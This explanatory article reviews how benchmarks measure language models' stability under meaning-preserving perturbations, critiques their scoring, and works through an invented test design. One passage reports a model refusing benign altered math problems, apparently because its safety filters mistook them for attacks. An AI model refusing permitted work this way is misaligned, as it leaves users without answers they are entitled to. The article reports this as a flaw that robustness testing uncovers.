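For *FLUKE*, Otmakhova and colleagues made 17 kinds of small edit, including misspellings, passive sentences, negation and Singaporean English. They applied all 17 to four classification tasks and 13 to two tasks that require a written answer, with about 100 edited items for each combination of edit and task. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on every task, and three older models on the classification tasks only.

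Their instability score is

U = (100/N) × Σ |mᵢ − oᵢ|

where N is the number of items, and oᵢ and mᵢ are 1 if the model is right about the original and edited item, respectively, and 0 if it is wrong. The score counts gains as well as losses. If an edit changes the correct answer, the model must change its answer too. The table shows average scores across models for some of the edits.

| Edit | Finding names in a text | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | School mathematics | Following instructions |
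|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed capitals | 11.5 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Names and objects from other regions | 25.8 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Active to passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Synonyms and similar replacements | 6.5 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Average of all edits | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.9 | 10.5 |

Changing the grammar made models unstable at resolving pronouns but had little effect on finding names. Regional changes had little effect on resolving pronouns but made models unstable at finding names, mostly by improving their results, because the new names were often easier to identify. The models' ranking also depended on the task. GPT-5 was the most stable at resolving pronouns and at mathematics, but GPT-4o, Claude and Llama were all more stable at finding names.

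Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent, natural edits cause more trouble than corrupted spelling. But their natural edits include negation and swapped roles, which can change the correct answer, so the comparison mixes reacting to a harmless change with missing a real one. Larger models also handled negation less well than any other edit. On mathematics, Llama's average instability fell from 10.8 with 8 billion parameters to 5.5 with 405 billion, but its instability under negation fell only from 22 to 18.

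### Thirteen reversible transformations

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided doubtful rewrites by using only changes that a program can undo exactly. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and altered them in 13 ways:

- Three changed words, for example by inserting "not not" before numbers and adjectives.
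- Three mixed the problem with a second one, alternating by line, word or character.
- Three reversed the order of sentences, of words, or of the letters in each word.
- Four wrote the text into a grid, for example around the edge of a rectangle or in a zigzag.

Each prompt included the rule for decoding the text, except for the double negatives, which needed no explanation. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 percent. Among the five open models, Qwen3 30B's accuracy fell by 47 percent and Nemotron 7B's by 53 percent.

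Some layouts were much harder than others. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99 percent when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65 percent when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3 30B scored 16 percent with rows and about 1 percent with columns. Writing in columns separates the letters of a word, most of which stay side by side when the text is written in rows.

These transformations preserve all the information, but they require a model to apply a decoding rule as well as solve the problem. Asking for the decoded text alone would show which step failed. The limit of 32,000 output tokens may also have caused some failures. Nemotron 7B used an average of 27,000 tokens on the rectangle task and solved nothing, so many of its attempts probably hit the limit. The strongest models may have benefited from memorization, since the problems were public before these models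 appeared.

### Eight transformations and a similarity score

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested seven models on 19 science and mathematics problems. Each problem came in eight versions: unchanged, paraphrased, with its facts reordered, longer, shorter, in an academic setting, in a business setting, and with a contrasting scenario added. An embedding model compared each solution with a reference solution. A response counted as stable if its similarity to the reference differed by less than 0.05 from that of the response to the original problem.

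| Model | Average similarity to the reference | Stable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 70B | 0.667 | 50.7% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.618 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.529 | 69.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.514 | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.470 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 64.5% |

De Zarzà and colleagues report that larger models were more fragile within each family. The stability rates support this only for Qwen3. In the other two families with more than one size, the larger model was stable more often, although Hermes 4 405B's scores changed more on average than those of the 70B version.

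The measurements are also weak. Embedding similarity is an unreliable sign that a solution is correct. Each model answered each version only once, with random word choice turned on, so some of the instability is ordinary variation between runs. The 1,024-token limit on responses could have cut off models that reason at length. The published rates fit 152 comparisons (19 problems times eight versions), so they seem to include the unchanged version. If that version was also the baseline, it was compared with itself, and an eighth of all responses were automatically stable.

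The contrasting scenario lowered every model's average similarity, by 0.088 to 0.449. De Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that this change does not strictly preserve meaning and call it a negative control. Yet they include it in their average change in score, where any response to it counts against the model.

### Why one average is hard to interpret

In the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 percent of its accuracy on average, almost the same as Nemotron 7B. But Claude's loss came mainly from refusing to process the altered prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attacks. Nemotron tried to solve the problems and failed. The similar averages therefore reflect different faults, which would need different remedies.

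An average also depends on how many items of each kind the tester includes. Thomas and Thomas (2026) reworded mathematical statements in eight ways in *FormInv* and asked nine models whether the statements were true. When the rewording reversed a comparison, such as by changing "√x ≥ 0" to "0 ≤ √x", Claude Sonnet failed 16.7 percent of the time and GPT-4o never did. When it replaced a term with its definition, Claude failed about 6 percent of the time and GPT-4o 10 percent.

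Suppose that a test uses only these two changes and that a share w of its items have reversed comparisons. The expected failure rates, in percent, are:

- Claude: 16.7w + 6(1 − w)
- GPT-4o: 10(1 − w)

The two models score equally when w is about 0.19. Claude would score higher on a test with 10 percent reversed comparisons, and GPT-4o would score higher on one with 50 percent, although neither model had changed.

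*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports the worst result across several transformations instead of the average, so a good result on one can't offset a bad result on another. However, the score tends to fall as testers add transformations.

Romanou and colleagues instead measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. If a model answers a share p of a question's versions correctly, the variance within that question is p(1 − p). This is 0 when every version gets the same result and 0.25 when half are right. They average this over the questions and divide by the total variance. Differences between versions accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models they tested, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gains and losses cannot cancel in this measure, but it depends on the choice of perturbations. It also includes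 random variation, because they ran each version only once.

Results on unaltered tasks can't replace these tests. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), a test of ten recent models working as agents, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64 percent on one set of unaltered tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max lost almost three times as much as Hunyuan-3-High under perturbation. The exact ratio is uncertain because the set had only 25 original tasks.

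### A complete design

The following example uses invented passages and scores. It tests whether two models, A and B, can rebuild a text after four kinds of change, and whether they detect when one fact is different.

The second part is a meaning-changing control, which *FormInv* lacks. Every statement in that test is true, so a model that always answered "true" would get a perfect score. *Invariant Atoms* (2026), a study of models' internal representations, used both kinds of change, with an average of about 24 variants that preserved the meaning of each text and 21 that changed it. Here, each passage has a single twin in which one fact is reversed. One passage begins:

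> Ilda Morven runs the ferry at Tesk. On 3 May the rudder jammed, and she cancelled the morning crossing. She refunded the fares.

In the twin, the last sentence is "She kept the fares." This is the less expected outcome, so a model that guesses will probably get it wrong. The altered versions of that sentence might be:

| Version | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | She paid back the ticket money. | She held on to the ticket money. |
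| Emoji | 👩 💵 ➡️ 👥 | 👩 🔒 💵 |
| Fragments | … refunded … fares | … kept … fares |
| Shuffled words | fares the refunded she | fares the kept she |

The test has seven steps:

1. Write 30 passages about invented people and events, and list 20 facts in each before altering anything.
2. Write a twin for each passage that reverses one of the facts and leaves the other 19 alone.
3. Have an encoder that is unrelated to either model make the synonym and emoji versions, and use a program to make the fragments and shuffle the words within each sentence. Treat both twins identically except for the reversed fact. For emoji, this means encoding the shared sentences only once.
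4. Ask people whether the synonyms kept all the facts and whether each altered pair still shows which twin is which. Leave pairs that no longer do so out of the reversal score.
5. Give each decoder one text at a time in a new session, with an instruction to rebuild the passage and mark lost details as unknown.
6. Run every text five times, including the unaltered passages. With 30 pairs and five versions, this produces 1,500 reconstructions per model.
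7. Remove the labels and mix the reconstructions before people score them. For the reversed fact, scorers answer a neutral question, such as "What happened to the fares?", without knowing which twin the model received.

Scorers also compare some reconstructions with the fact lists of unrelated passages to find the floor. Suppose the floor is 5 percent and both models recover 95 percent of the facts from unaltered passages, which is the ceiling.

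### Results for the two models

In these invented results, a model passes a pair if most of its runs give the right version of the reversed fact for both twins.

| Version | Facts recovered by A | Facts recovered by B | Usable pairs | Pairs passed by A | Pairs passed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 90% | 75% | 30 | 9 | 24 |
| Shuffled words | 85% | 65% | 30 | 8 | 23 |
| Fragments | 65% | 50% | 25 | 3 | 17 |
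| Emoji | 40% | 30% | 15 | 1 | 6 |

Model A recovers more facts from every version. With synonyms, its rescaled score is (90 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 0.94, compared with 0.78 for Model B. With emoji, A scores 0.39 and B scores 0.28. If the tester reported only these scores, A would look clearly better.

But A passes 9 of the 30 synonym pairs, while B passes 24. This weakness barely lowers the fact scores because the reversed fact is only one of 20. A model could get that fact wrong in every twin and still recover 95 percent of the facts.

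The separate scores for each twin help explain A's failures. Suppose that with synonyms, A is right about 28 of the 30 expected outcomes but only 10 of the 30 surprising ones. Guessing would get about 15 of each right, so A is giving the usual outcome even when the text contradicts it. If A passes 29 of the 30 unaltered pairs, it can follow the reversal in ordinary wording, and the synonyms make it fall back on what usually happens.

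These results would support using A to find the subject of a damaged text or to suggest details for someone to check, but not relying on its account of an unusual event. B's results show that its account of the reversed fact usually depends on the text, although B leaves out more of the other facts.

Precision would show whether B's claims about those facts are also more often right. Suppose that for a typical fragment version, 13 of A's 20 claims are right, and 10 of B's 11 are. A's precision is then 65 percent and B's is 91 percent, so B would be the safer choice where a wrong detail does more harm than a missing one.

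A tester should also check that the difference between the models is more than chance. Suppose that both models pass 7 of the synonym pairs, only A passes 2, only B passes 17 and neither passes 4. McNemar's test can compare two models on the same pairs:

(17 − 2)² / (17 + 2) = 225/19 ≈ 11.8

This is well above the 3.84 needed for significance. When analyzing the facts recovered, the tester should treat the 30 passages as the sample, not the 600 facts, because facts from the same passage tend to be recovered or lost together. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested models on computer-chip designs and handled a similar problem by treating each pair of programs as one unit when estimating uncertainty.

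### Testing changes singly and together

Testing each perturbation separately can make a model look more robust than it is, because the intact part of the text may help it recover the meaning. In "Mara advanced her bicycle to Tom", "advanced" is a poor synonym for "lent", but the word order still shows that Mara gave Tom something. In "bicycle Tom her to lent Mara", the words are scrambled, but "lent" still identifies the event. "Bicycle Tom her to advanced Mara" has neither clue and could be about someone moving forward on a bicycle.

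A two-by-two design tests this with four versions of each text: unaltered, with poor synonyms, shuffled, and with both changes. Let P₀, P₁, P₂ and P₁₂ be the model's scores on them, in that order. The interaction is the sum of the two separate drops minus the combined drop:

δ = (P₀ − P₁) + (P₀ − P₂) − (P₀ − P₁₂) = P₀ − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂

If δ is 0, the combined drop equals the sum of the separate drops. If δ is negative, the combined drop is larger than that sum. Suppose a model scores 95 percent on unaltered texts, 80 percent with poor synonyms, 85 percent with shuffled words and 50 percent with both. The separate drops are 15 and 10 points, but the combined drop is 45, so δ is −20. This would fit a model that uses word order to interpret poor synonyms and uses the words' meanings to reconstruct a shuffled order.

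*Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* used this formula with two real perturbations: rewriting in the style of a second-language speaker, and typing errors. These are its results for school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using the rewriting rules based on Arabic and the highest rate of typing errors:

| Version | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
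| Unaltered | 96.8% | 76.9% |
| Rewritten | 71.7% | 54.5% |
| Typing errors | 91.0% | 58.1% |
| Both | 64.6% | 37.2% |
| Interaction (δ), in points | −1.3 | +1.5 |

Both interactions are close to zero. Across four models, eight sets of rewriting rules and three error rates, every GSM8K interaction is within 4.0 points of zero. (The paper gives their standard deviation as 5.7 points, which is impossible for values in this range.) Averages can again hide differences between models. On MT-Bench, where another model grades conversations from 0 to 5, the average interaction was −0.03, but it was +0.12 for Qwen2.5 7B and −0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

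The sign of an interaction can depend on how the tester defines "no interaction". Typing errors alone cut Llama's score from 76.9 to 58.1 percent, leaving it with 76 percent of its original score. If they had also left it with 76 percent of its score on the rewritten problems, it would have scored 41.2 percent with both changes. It scored 37.2 percent, so by this measure the two changes together did more harm than expected, whereas by δ they did slightly less. Scores near the floor cause a similar problem because they have little room to fall. A report should therefore give all four scores as well as δ.

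People should also check the combined versions, because two changes that each leave a text readable may together make it unanswerable. In the same study, people judged that the essential content was kept in 92 percent of the combined versions with the lowest rate of typing errors and 71 percent of those with the highest.

The order in which a program applies the changes can also matter. In an example from *perturber*, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining them gives "HelloWorld", while joining them first gives "Helloworld". When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of perturbations to MMLU questions, some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45 percent, far more than single perturbations did. Reversing the order of a pair could also change the result substantially. When combining synonyms with shuffling, it is safer to replace the words first, because a model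 asked to find synonyms in a shuffled sentence might also restore its order.

A two-by-two design is useful only if each change alters one thing. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* compares ordinary sentences, sentences with nonsense content words, shuffled lists of real words and shuffled lists of nonsense words. But the lists also omit function words such as "the" and "to", so a difference between a sentence and a list could come from the missing words, the changed order or both. Keeping the function words in the lists would isolate the effect of order.

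Testing every combination of four perturbations would require 16 versions of each text, even if the perturbations in each combination were applied in only one order. A tester can instead start with pairs in which one change is likely to remove the clues that help a model repair the other. For a pair that changes wording and word order, testing both twins with neither change, each change alone, and both together would show whether the model still follows a reversed fact when neither the words nor their order is reliable.
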